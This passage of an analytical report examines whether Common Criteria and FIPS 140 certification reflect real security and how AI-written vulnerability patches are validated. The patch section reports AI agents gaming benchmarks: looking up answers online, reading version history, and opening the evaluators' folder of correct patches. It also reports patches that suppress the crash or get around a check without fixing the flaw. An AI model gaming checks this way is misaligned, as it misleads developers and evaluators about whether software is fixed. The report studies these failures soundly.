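- Among all 5,356 certificates, it is 362 / 5,356, or about 7%.
- Among the 684 that the program could match, it is 362 / 684, or about 53%.

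The 7% underestimates the share of products with known flaws because it counts every unmatched product as having none. The project's documentation warns that a missing match does not show whether a product is affected. The 53% is probably too high. Products get these standard names largely because somebody has reported a vulnerability in them, so the matched products are not a random sample.

From the data alone, the share of products with a known flaw could be anywhere from 7% to 94%. It would be 7% if none of the 4,672 unmatched products had a known flaw, and (362 + 4,672) / 5,356, or 94%, if all of them did. This range assumes every match is correct and leaves out unreported flaws.

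The matching method also makes a large difference to the results. In an earlier talk, *Do security certification schemes improve security?*, Janovsky (2022) reported that 616 of 4,892 certificates had a vulnerability. The later analysis found 362 of 5,356. The products can't have improved that much in the meantime, so most of the change presumably comes from the method.

### Levels, counts and severity

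To compare levels with flaws, Janovsky and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of products and d is the difference between a product's two ranks. Suppose five products at EAL1 to EAL5 have flaws with average severities of 9.5, 5, 7, 8 and 6 out of 10. From lowest to highest, their severity ranks are 5, 1, 3, 4 and 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The EAL1 product has the worst flaws, but the EAL2 product has milder flaws than any of the three above it.

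The link between EAL and severity in the real data is about as loose as in this example. The researchers left out smartcards and counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid. These are the main results from their table:

| Requirement | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN, vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
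| ATE_COV, test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| ATE_IND, independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| ALC_CMC, version and change control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| ALC_FLR, procedures for correcting flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The number of flaws has no statistically significant correlation with EAL. Its correlation with AVA_VAN is significant, but at −0.08 it explains less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, but "moderate" seems more accurate, since EAL explains only about 8% of the variation in severity and AVA_VAN about 12%.

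The two columns also come from very different samples. The table lists 2,927 certificates for EAL, but the program had matched only 684 in total, so at least three quarters of the sample had no match and counted as having no flaws. So many false or uncertain zeros could easily hide a real link between EAL and the number of flaws.

Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one recorded flaw. The severity correlations are based on only about 190 certificates, a number inferred from the published significance levels. With that sample size, the 95% range for the EAL correlation is roughly −0.41 to −0.14. A link this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, but the data are not enough to show that AVA_VAN is a better guide than EAL.

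The earlier talk gave different results here too. EAL had a correlation of −0.12 with the number of flaws and −0.15 with their severity, while products with better test coverage tended to have more flaws, with a correlation of 0.14. Janovsky called some of these numbers "sketchy". The later ones come from a more careful analysis, but results that change this much with the method need confirmation from other data.

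### What else could explain the pattern

Evaluation plausibly causes the lower severity. If evaluators prioritize the more dangerous suspected flaws and vendors fix what the evaluators find, the remaining flaws should be milder on average, even if the total hardly changes.

But this explanation doesn't fit the whole table. ALC_CMC covers how the vendor labels versions and controls changes, which has little to do with finding dangerous flaws, yet it correlates with severity as strongly as AVA_VAN does. The requirements tend to rise together from one EAL to the next, so the study can't separate their effects. Something else that high-level products share could also be responsible.

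Higher levels could go with less severe flaws because of the type of product, even if evaluation had no effect. For example, every network appliance might be at EAL2 and have flaws with an average severity of 8, because attackers can reach it remotely, while every disk-encryption program might be at EAL4 and have flaws averaging 5, because attackers first need the computer. The code in sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis* excludes smartcards but analyzes the other types of product together, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

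Another problem is that researchers look for flaws more in popular products. If a popular product has 10 flaws and researchers find 80% of them, the database lists 8. If an obscure product has 40 flaws and researchers find 10% of them, the database lists 4, and the product looks safer. The positive figures for ALC_FLR may reflect a similar effect. Better procedures for correcting flaws are unlikely to cause flaws, but vendors that have them may publish more of the flaws they find.

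The smartcard industry doesn't use the database as its main way to report flaws, so the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smartcards, ROCA and the Titan flaw, affecting 23 certificates. Including smartcards would have added many high-level products with almost no recorded flaws, and the correlation would have looked much stronger because of reporting habits rather than better security. The researchers were right to leave them out, but this removes most of the evidence about high levels, since smartcards make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of trust*).

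Finally, every product in the study had a certificate, so the correlations show only how certified products differ from one another. Finding out whether certification reduces flaws would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones.

The evidence for FIPS 140 is no better so far. In 2024 Janovsky said the team was "failing at" matching validated modules to known vulnerabilities. In one example, the vulnerability's database entry and the module were for the same chip but different firmware. The project has published code for comparing FIPS 140 levels with recorded flaws, but no results.

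### One component in many certificates

The correlations also count each certificate as separate evidence, even though many certified products share parts. A passport may run an application on a certified operating system, which runs on a certified chip. The laboratory that examines the passport normally relies on the chip's evaluation instead of repeating it.

*Chain of trust* maps these connections by searching each product's documents for other products' certificate numbers. In November 2023 there were 2,712 such references among 5,394 products. Some only point to an older version of the same product, so the researchers labeled 400 references by hand and trained a program to recognize the ones that indicate a shared component. They estimate that the program misclassifies about 10% of references.

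About 62% of smartcards reuse a certified component, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. An Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw had the most dependents, with 77 other products relying on it directly or indirectly. The ten most widely used components were in 23% of valid smartcards.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 15 groups of connected products to estimate how far a flaw might spread. On average, a serious flaw in a group's most widely used component could reach about 70% of the group. This is an estimate of exposure, since a product may never use the faulty function. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

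The same team repeated the analysis in 2025 with almost 6,000 certificates. The summary in sec-certs' *Research* again describes a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. The detailed figures in *Chain of trust* support this for active smartcards but not clearly for all products. In a March 2026 talk, team members Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda said that 16% of active smartcards use the top ten components. That share is lower than in 2023, but the risk is still concentrated in a few chips.

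Components with a wider reach also tend to have a higher EAL, with a correlation of 0.23. This makes sense because a chip that many products rely on deserves closer examination. A flaw missed in a high-level evaluation may therefore affect many other certificates. A researcher who counts the affected certificates would record dozens of failures from a single cause.

Sometimes a product misuses a sound component. The smartcard with the Minerva flaw relied on a certified Atmel library that offered both secure and fast functions. According to the library's security target, the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. With sec-certs, the team found 32 other certificates that referred directly to the affected library versions and whose products might have the same problem.

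References between certificates show only certified components, so they can miss shared software such as OpenSSL. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025) report in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications* that OpenSSL appears in the documents of 1,084 out of 6,446 Common Criteria certificates. The share is over 35% for network products and operating systems. Some documents may mention OpenSSL without the product using it, but a serious flaw in it could still affect many products that look unconnected in the reference map.

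### What a study would need to show an effect

A convincing study would compare products of the same type and similar size, some uncertified and others certified at different levels. Researchers would spend the same time looking for flaws in each product, with the same tools and without knowing its level. They would record which flaws were inside the target of evaluation and count a flaw in a shared component only once. AI systems such as those that found the wolfSSL flaws could make this much cheaper, at least for software.

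The study would still have to be fairly large. Suppose such a search finds a serious flaw in 50% of uncertified products and 35% of certified ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 products in each group. If the certified figure were 40%, they would need about 385 in each group.

Careful vendors may be more likely to seek certification, and their products might have had fewer flaws anyway. A scheme could solve this problem by picking some products at random for a longer vulnerability analysis, then having the same outside team search all the products, chosen or not, for flaws a year later.

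As a simpler first step, schemes could publish how many exploitable flaws each laboratory found and the vendor fixed before certification. Laboratories already record their findings in private reports. The numbers would be direct evidence that evaluation removes some flaws, though they wouldn't show how many remained.

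## Whether a certificate still holds after the product changes

Repairing a vulnerability creates a new version of the product, and the certificate covers only the old one. When a security patch appears, an operator who has to use certified products must therefore either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version and its flaw, which attackers can now read about.

When a vendor patches a validated module, the original version stays validated but the patched one isn't, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated in August 2026). NIST still strongly recommends patching, and wants the vendor to have a laboratory test the new version soon afterwards. It says the validation program has neither the information nor the authority to decide for an agency whether to patch. This is good security advice, but an agency that follows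 it will run an unvalidated module for a while, and only the vendor can get that module validated.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* shows a risk of staying with a validated version. In August 2026, OpenSSL's newest validated module was version 3.1.2, from 2023, whose certificate runs until March 2030. OpenSSL listed 57 CVEs (entries in the main public catalog of vulnerabilities) announced after that version. Most concerned other parts of the library, which operators can patch without touching the module, but five appear to affect the module itself.

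OpenSSL offers workarounds for these five flaws. Some are easy, such as rejecting very large keys before the module checks them. Another flaw leaks information through the time an ECDSA signature takes, and OpenSSL advises against signing where an attacker could be running code in the same data center. Cloud customers rarely know who else rents machines there, so patching seems the better choice for them.

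The case for staying on the certified version is stronger with hardware that stores keys. Hurst's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* (Unmitigated Risk) describes how the hacking group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key that had left its isolated environment, and used it to forge login tokens. A key that can't leave a hardware device is much harder to steal this way, even if the firmware is old. But the firmware still interprets commands from outside, and a flaw there could let an attacker past the device's boundary. Operators may also have no patch to install, as when Yubico needed NIST's approval before it could ship replacement keys.

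### Carrying a certificate forward

Both schemes let a vendor get a changed product certified without starting again. Under Common Criteria this is called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis report listing each change and its effect on the evidence from the evaluation. If the certification body agrees that evaluators don't need to re-examine the product, it treats the change as minor and publishes a short maintenance report. Otherwise the change is major, and a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing whatever earlier results still apply.

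The number of changed lines doesn't determine whether a change is minor or major. Renaming a product may be minor even if it touches hundreds of files, while changing one line in the login check could be major.

Certificate maintenance does not include a new vulnerability analysis. If a laboratory searched a product for flaws in 2022 and the scheme accepted a minor change in 2026, the certificate still depends on the 2022 search. A vendor who wants newer evidence can ask for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tries current attacks on the unchanged product.

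For FIPS 140, the rules are in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*. Its May 2025 edition has twelve kinds of submission, of which four matter most after a change to the code:

| Change | What the laboratory does | Where the submission waits |
|---|---|---|
| Affects nothing relevant to security | Confirms this and reruns the tests that the change affects | A separate queue, meant to be faster |
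| Repairs a published vulnerability | Tests the repaired version | An expedited route |
| Involves less than 30% security changes | Tests the changed parts | The main queue, with new modules |
| Goes further than that | Tests the whole module | The main queue |

The first row describes the FIPS 140 equivalent of a minor change. Correcting the wording of an error message would normally qualify, but repairing a flaw in the cryptography would not. The laboratory has to verify the vendor's description of the change, for example by comparing the old and new source code, but it doesn't have to repeat the algorithm tests. It can test a single configuration if it justifies leaving the others on the certificate.

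### What the update records show

Janovsky and colleagues looked at whether Common Criteria maintenance updates repair known flaws. They searched for certificates where a vulnerability had become public after certification but before a maintenance update, then read the update documents by hand. This gave them 25 updates, all with some analysis of vulnerabilities. Three things troubled them:

- One update left the vulnerable feature in the product. The feature was off by default, and the vendor changed the instructions so that administrators would keep it off.
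- One product received repairs for three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three were public before the scheme first certified it.
- Several updates argued that a vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation. The reasons were in the impact analysis report, which isn't public.

The second case is the hardest to excuse, because even the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis includes a search of public sources. The laboratory may have known about the flaws and judged that nobody could exploit them in the evaluated configuration, but outsiders can't tell. Keeping a dangerous feature switched off can work well if administrators follow the instructions, though in Patel's experience many never find them. The arguments about scope may also be correct. OpenSSL argues the same way about most of its flaws, but it publishes its verdict on each flaw, so others can dispute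 it.

The twenty-five updates show that a buyer may learn very little from a maintenance report about whether a flaw is gone. They were all chosen because a vulnerability was involved, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

Hurst examined the public records of 415 FIPS 140 modules and found that 324 (78%) showed no update after the initial validation. Hurst takes this as a sign that validated code changes little while AI systems get better at finding flaws in it.

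That reading is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove that 324 vendors shipped no fix. A vendor can release a repaired version and never submit it for validation. It can also repair a bootloader or another component outside the boundary, which may leave the record unchanged. A resubmission sometimes leads to a new certificate number, so the old entry may not show the change. The public record also can't show which corrections a vendor has added, as with the copies of U-Boot that Unmitigated Risk described. Some modules may have been validated too recently to need a repair.

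The other 91 modules did not necessarily receive security fixes either, because a vendor can update a record just to correct its contact details.

Peter Hesse, who commented on Hurst's post, blames the rules rather than lazy vendors. Hesse writes that changing the code requires another costly validation that takes a year or more, so leaving a bug alone is cheaper. Hesse probably overstates the wait for fixes to published vulnerabilities, which have the expedited route, but the vendor still has to hire a laboratory. Hesse suggests that NIST rerun its automated algorithm tests after every bug fix and publish how out of date each certificate is. Publishing this seems especially useful, because buyers currently can't distinguish a product that never changed from one with many unvalidated patches.

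### How long validation takes

OpenSSL 3.5 was validated about 19 months after its release. OpenSSL (2025) announced in October 2025, about six months after the release, that it had submitted the module. The remaining 13 months were spent on government review and waiting for it. Testing usually takes less time than this. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing laboratory, estimates two to four months for a typical level 1 module.

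OpenSSL submitted version 3.5.4, but according to Hurst the certificate lists version 3.5.9. The versions in between repaired two flaws in the module. Without those repairs, NIST would have issued a new certificate for code with publicly known vulnerabilities. NIST's rules make a sensible exception that lets vendors add such repairs while they answer the reviewers' comments. Many operators still have to wait for the companies that build OpenSSL into their products to package and test the new module.

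The queue has become shorter since then:

| Date | Modules in process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| July 24, 2026 | 244 | sec-certs |
| September 10, 2026 | 198 | sec-certs |
| November 30, 2026 | 181 | NIST |

The two middle figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and the latest comes from NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which names 172 of the 181 modules. Reviewers were working on 69 of them, and only 13 were waiting for a reviewer to start. By the definitions in NIST's *Modules In Process*, another 65 were back with their laboratories, which had to answer comments or correct the submission.

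Of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer, nine had waited about a month or less. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had waited since 2025, one for almost 16 months. Long waits used to be normal. sec-certs recorded an Amazon security component on the list for 377 days until June 2026. It waited 329 days for a reviewer, and the review and exchange of comments took 48.

A vendor that joined the queue in late 2026 would probably wait a few weeks for a reviewer, then some months for review and comments. This estimate is rough because the list shows how long modules have been in their current state, not how long they will stay there. It also doesn't cover urgent repairs, because the list includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate and so leaves out the expedited route for published vulnerabilities.

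### When somebody finds a flaw

NIST, its Canadian partner and the laboratory investigate if somebody reports a flaw in a validated module. The two governments can then revoke the validation, add a caveat to the public record or change nothing. They may also tell the laboratory's accreditor that the laboratory's work may have fallen short.

When a flaw is found in a validated product, NIST considers how serious the flaw is, how soon the vendor can correct it and whether the vendor reported it voluntarily. NIST may keep the validation active until the repaired version passes, then remove the flawed version from the certificate. This gives vendors a reason to report flaws, but in the meantime the public record lists the flawed version as validated and omits the repaired one.

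EUCC gives the vendor more explicit duties. The vendor must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyze how each one affects the certified product. If the product probably no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the vendor must send the analysis to the certification body without undue delay. The analysis considers attack potential, as the original evaluation did, so not every flaw affects the certificate.

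If the flaw matters and the vendor can repair it, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no repair is possible, the body withdraws the certificate. It can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the parties resolve a problem, and the national authority can extend the suspension to at most a year.

EUCC also partly resolves the conflict between patching a product and keeping it certified. A vendor can have the laboratory examine its patching process during the original evaluation. If somebody later finds a critical vulnerability, the vendor may release a patch while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. Customers get the patch sooner, but it has had no independent check when they install it.

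The older Common Criteria schemes seem to have rarely withdrawn certificates because of a known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests that they were withdrawn early. Only two had a recorded vulnerability. The researchers concluded that most early withdrawals had other causes, but public records don't include the reasons, and their method misses some vulnerabilities.

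Withdrawing or replacing a certificate helps only if operators hear about it. When the BSI certified corrected TPMs after EUCLEAK, Roche prompted heise online to ask how customers would learn about affected products. A BSI spokesperson said that manufacturers inform their own customers where necessary, and that some products can't be updated, so their operators may have to manage the risk in other ways.

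This chain of messages had already failed with the ROCA flaw. In June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider sent an incident memo to all EU members. It named two affected smartcard products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon, which made the chip. Estonia's cards used a different chip with the same faulty library, so the memo didn't alert the Estonian government. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards.

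### No known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products sold in the EU that contain software, whether or not they are certified. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must supply these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. For as long as they support a product, they must also fix newly found flaws without delay.

The reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

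The main requirement can be checked because it covers only "known" flaws. An inspector can list the product's components, look them up in public catalogs and test whether each recorded flaw can be exploited in the product. One working exploit for a published flaw would refute the manufacturer's claim.

But the word "known" also makes the claim much weaker than a claim that no vulnerabilities exist. The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years, and for nearly all of that time it would not have counted as a known vulnerability, because nobody is known to have noticed it. A manufacturer could also have fewer known flaws because it looked less hard for them. The Act counters this by requiring regular security tests and a record of the product's components, though it can't specify how good those tests must be.

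The reporting duty is even narrower. If an AI system finds a serious flaw and somebody reports it privately to the manufacturer, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

The Act may also conflict with how FIPS 140 works in practice. US rules encourage agencies to stay with the validated version, while the Act will stop manufacturers from selling that version in the EU if it has a known exploitable flaw. A company that sells in both markets may need two versions for a time, or a workaround that prevents attackers from exploiting the flaw.

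### Faster discovery and older certificates

A product can stop meeting the Act's requirement overnight, without any change to its code, when somebody publishes a flaw in it. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. In October, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

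A simple model shows how this affects a certificate. Suppose people publish flaws in a product at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that nobody publishes one within t years is

e^(−λt)

| Average rate | No published flaw in 19 months | No published flaw in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years (λ = 0.2) | 73% | 37% |
| Twice as fast (λ = 0.4) | 53% | 14% |
| Four times as fast (λ = 0.8) | 28% | 2% |

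At the lowest rate, the product has a reasonable chance of going through a five-year certificate without a published flaw. If the rate doubles, that chance falls to about one in seven. The chance that somebody will publish a flaw during a validation as long as OpenSSL's is almost even.

These rates are invented, and the total for all software is a poor guide to any one product. OpenSSL's list has 57 vulnerabilities, 39 of which became public in the first eight months of 2026, at roughly eight times the earlier monthly rate. Only two of those 39 appear to affect the validated 3.1.2 module, compared with three in the preceding two and a half years. These numbers are too small to show whether flaws in the module are also appearing faster, but they suggest that the module's small boundary keeps many new discoveries from affecting the certificate.

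Many of the newly published flaws had been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that products have become less secure. Operators who install the repairs should end up safer, but those who stay with the certified version keep the flaws, and their attackers have a longer list to try. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, if the total more than doubles, so does the number they exploit.

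The expedited route for repairs will matter more than the main queue. Lawlor estimated in 2025 that the whole FIPS 140 program had about 15 people. If AI systems start finding flaws in validated modules as quickly as in other software, a staff that small may struggle to review the repairs.

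## How AI-written patches and audits are checked now

AI systems already write security patches for widely used software. OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects, sends vulnerability reports to C and C++ developers, and Google attaches patches from its CodeMender system to some of these reports. Developers can check such a patch in six main ways, listed roughly in order of increasing effort and strength.

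| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the known exploit | That particular attack no longer works | Variants of the attack, broken features |
| The project's existing tests | The features with tests still work | Features without tests, the vulnerability itself |
| Fuzzing | A flood of generated inputs caused no crash | Inputs nobody tried, errors that don't cause a crash |
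| Comparison with a reference fix | The program behaves like a trusted version on the inputs tried | Other inputs, mistakes in the reference |
| Review by a person or a model | The reviewer found nothing wrong | Whatever the reviewer missed |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input | Properties nobody stated, differences between the model and the real machine |

The largest public trial of such systems was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, a US defense research agency. Systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 63 known vulnerabilities in the scored programs. The organizers wrote most of them for the contest so that models could not have seen them in training. A working exploit earned up to two points and a patch up to six.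 The organizers ran each patch against the exploits from all the teams and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), inspected the patches by hand afterwards.

### Replay and existing tests

Recent AI agents almost always pass exploit replay. On *SEC-bench*, a set of 300 C and C++ tasks, the best patching score was 34% when the benchmark came out. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

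In 92 tasks, the developers fixed code outside the functions that were active when the program crashed. In 64% of these tasks, the agent changed one of those active functions, and its patches passed. These patches probably often blocked the crash without correcting its cause.

An agent may also reproduce a fix it has already seen. On average, a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' published fix. Such a patch may be good, but it is weak evidence that the agent can fix a new vulnerability, which will have no published fix. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) caught one agent searching the web for the answer, another reading the project's version history, and a third opening a folder where the evaluators kept the correct patch.

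A broken test setup can also look like a successful patch, because an exploit can't work on a program that no longer starts. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records whether the exploit worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, and gives no credit for inconclusive runs.

A project's existing tests mainly catch broken features. Le and colleagues tested patches for 112 past bugs in 84 projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, 97.3% of the patches passed the existing tests, but only 77.7% stopped the exploit. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 10.3% of the patches left the program working but still insecure. These failures may be the most dangerous because users would notice nothing wrong.

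### Fuzzing and fresh attacks

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. Meta (2025) used one in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 bugs in C and C++ code. After a patch passed replay, Meta fuzzed the patched program for ten minutes. Security experts then examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted only five. Longer fuzzing would probably not have caught most of the other 39, because a program can give wrong answers without crashing.

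Fuzzing works better when it starts from the known exploit. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that follows the exploit's path through the program and then branches off. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing. Patches from the three best agents passed replay of the known exploit in over 97% of the 213 tasks in PatchBench, but withstood all the crashing inputs in only 76% to 82%.

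An AI system can also test a patch by attacking it. Iranmanesh and colleagues paired an agent that writes patches with one that tries to get past them, and ran the pair on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41 runs, the attacker succeeded after the patch had blocked its original exploit. Some of the new exploits may be only slight variations on the old ones, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the attacker found a substantially different route.

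The attacks did not become less successful in later rounds. The attacker broke 41% of the patches it faced in the first round and 37%, 53% and 50% in the next three, although only eight runs reached the fourth round. Patching with this feedback raised the final patch's average block rate against separately written exploits from 78% to 85%. It also raised the cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09, which seems cheap for important software.

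*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a lower figure for other exploits that testers already had. After a patch stopped the original exploit, at least one of these other exploits still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). Many of the intervals came from the same continuing sessions, so they are not all independent trials.

### Comparison with a reference fix

When developers repair a vulnerability, they often add a test of what the program should now do. Researchers can run the same test on an AI system's patch. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP.

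PHP's `range` function lists the values between two endpoints. A flaw made it treat some mixtures of numbers and text as pure text, which crashed PHP. The developers' fix sends such mixtures to the code for numbers. An AI-written patch instead produces an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, and the AI-written patch makes it return an error. The developers' new test checks for those ten numbers.

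Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems, each with two models, on 209 vulnerabilities. The systems produced 2,952 patches that passed replay and the existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42%) failed the developers' new tests. The researchers compared the other 1,702 with the developers' fixes by hand and judged that 172 had merely got around a check. In total, about 48% of the 2,952 patches were wrong. Trying again often didn't help, because for 28% of the vulnerabilities the systems produced patches that passed the basic tests but none that passed the new ones.

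Another method, differential testing, runs the patched program and the reference version on the same inputs and compares the results. Meta compared the programs' internal values after the patched function had finished. Of the 44 patches that the experts examined, this comparison rejected 32, all of them wrong, and passed 12, of which only five were correct. Shen and colleagues compared final results instead, because two correct programs can reach the same answer by different steps.

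The reference can also be wrong. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, and a malicious archive could make it write files elsewhere. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. For the folder `/tmp/x/target`, the check rejects `/tmp/x/other/f` but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. The developers corrected this more than nine years later. Iranmanesh and colleagues demonstrated gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied.

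Strict tests sometimes reject good patches too. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five security tests had failed valid alternative fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. Le and colleagues describe an agent that fixed the bug and also improved a test file. The evaluators' own changes to that file could then no longer be applied, so the system recorded a failure.

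Researchers can measure how good an AI system is by comparing its patches with reference fixes. A newly found vulnerability has no reference fix, so a developer with a new patch has to rely on the other checks.

### What human reviewers reject

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues gave its 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler patching agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed replay and the functional tests, but reviewers found 20 of them wrong. The other agent, MultiRetrieval, produced 57 that passed, and reviewers found 26 of those wrong.

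Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of fixing the cause. One patch made an image library calculate the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program used more and more memory as it ran.

The two highest-scoring teams in the competition did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches judged incorrect. The winner, Team Atlanta, reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that it submitted plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities and received credit for 31. That is a failure rate of 26%, so the two accounts presumably count patches differently.

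Human review takes a lot of labor. Checking Claude Code's patches took one person-week, while producing them had cost about $120 in model use. Human review is also fallible, as shown by the flawed plexus-utils fix, which people wrote and kept.

This table compares how many patches failed a stricter check after passing a weaker one:

| Study and AI system | Weaker check | Stricter check | Failed the stricter check |
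|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Gemini 1.5 Pro, 113 bugs | Replay | Fuzzing and differential testing | 91% |
| Yu and colleagues: three repair systems, 209 vulnerabilities | Replay and existing tests | Developers' new tests | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Claude Code, 63 vulnerabilities | Replay and existing tests | Human review | 38% |
| Shen and colleagues: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 213 tasks | Replay | More exploits, differential testing and project tests | 39% |
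| Le and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7, 112 bugs | Replay | Developers' new tests | 33% |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because the bugs and checks differ from row to row. Meta's figure comes from older models and a basic tool that could change only one function. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause was far from the crash, which makes their tasks harder than usual.

Le and colleagues gave the same bugs to three models, which allows a fair comparison over time. The share of patches that stopped the exploit but failed the developers' test fell from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 33% with Opus 4.7. Newer models may do better. But a buyer who hears only that an AI system passes replay 97% of the time should assume that a substantial share of its patches are wrong.

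### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. This suits AI output well because the buyer has to trust only the checker, not the author, though the buyer still has to read what the proof assumes and what it proves.

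An AI system could prove that plexus-utils writes only files whose paths begin with the target folder's path. That proof could be valid for the 2016 fix, yet an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder named `target_EVIL`, because its path also begins with the path of `target`. Requiring a slash after the folder's name would exclude `target_EVIL`. But a program that refused every archive would meet that requirement too, so the buyer also needs a proof that the program unpacks legitimate files.

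Even both proofs might not be enough. A folder inside the target can be a link to another part of the disk, so a statement about the text of a path doesn't establish where the operating system puts the file. seL4's confidentiality proof had the same kind of gap because its model of the machine left out timing.

None of the patch benchmarks above uses machine-checked proofs, so there is no comparable pass rate. If AI systems make proofs easy to write, the main difficulty will be deciding what to prove.

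### Reports that find nothing

To score an auditor that reports no vulnerabilities, researchers need code that is known to have none. They have three substitutes for such code, but each has a problem.

The first is a version that developers have already fixed. But 40 of 101 official fixes had gaps, so a fix is a poor guarantee that the code is clean. A benchmark that treated the 2016 version of plexus-utils as clean would have scored an auditor higher for missing the remaining flaw than for finding it.

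Another option is to plant flaws and treat the rest of the code as clean. The AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws, but the teams also found 25 real vulnerabilities in 10 projects. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw. The organizers used them to look for unknown real flaws and gave no points for reporting that the code was clean, which was sensible because they couldn't have checked such a report.

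The third check is to wait for someone to disclose a vulnerability, which can take years. Developers eventually closed 14 of the gaps that Iranmanesh and colleagues had demonstrated, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

Planted flaws are more useful for measuring how good a search is. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the challenge programs for a total of 8,906 processor-hours. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. By the earlier formula, these rates mean that a fuzzer that finds nothing would lower a 30% suspicion of a flaw to about 10% for a C program, but only to 26% for a Java program.

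The true values are probably higher, which would make the search worth less. The researchers ran the fuzzers only on parts of the programs they knew were vulnerable, and the organizers had made some of the flaws easy to find. The real flaws left in well-tested software are the ones that earlier fuzzing missed.

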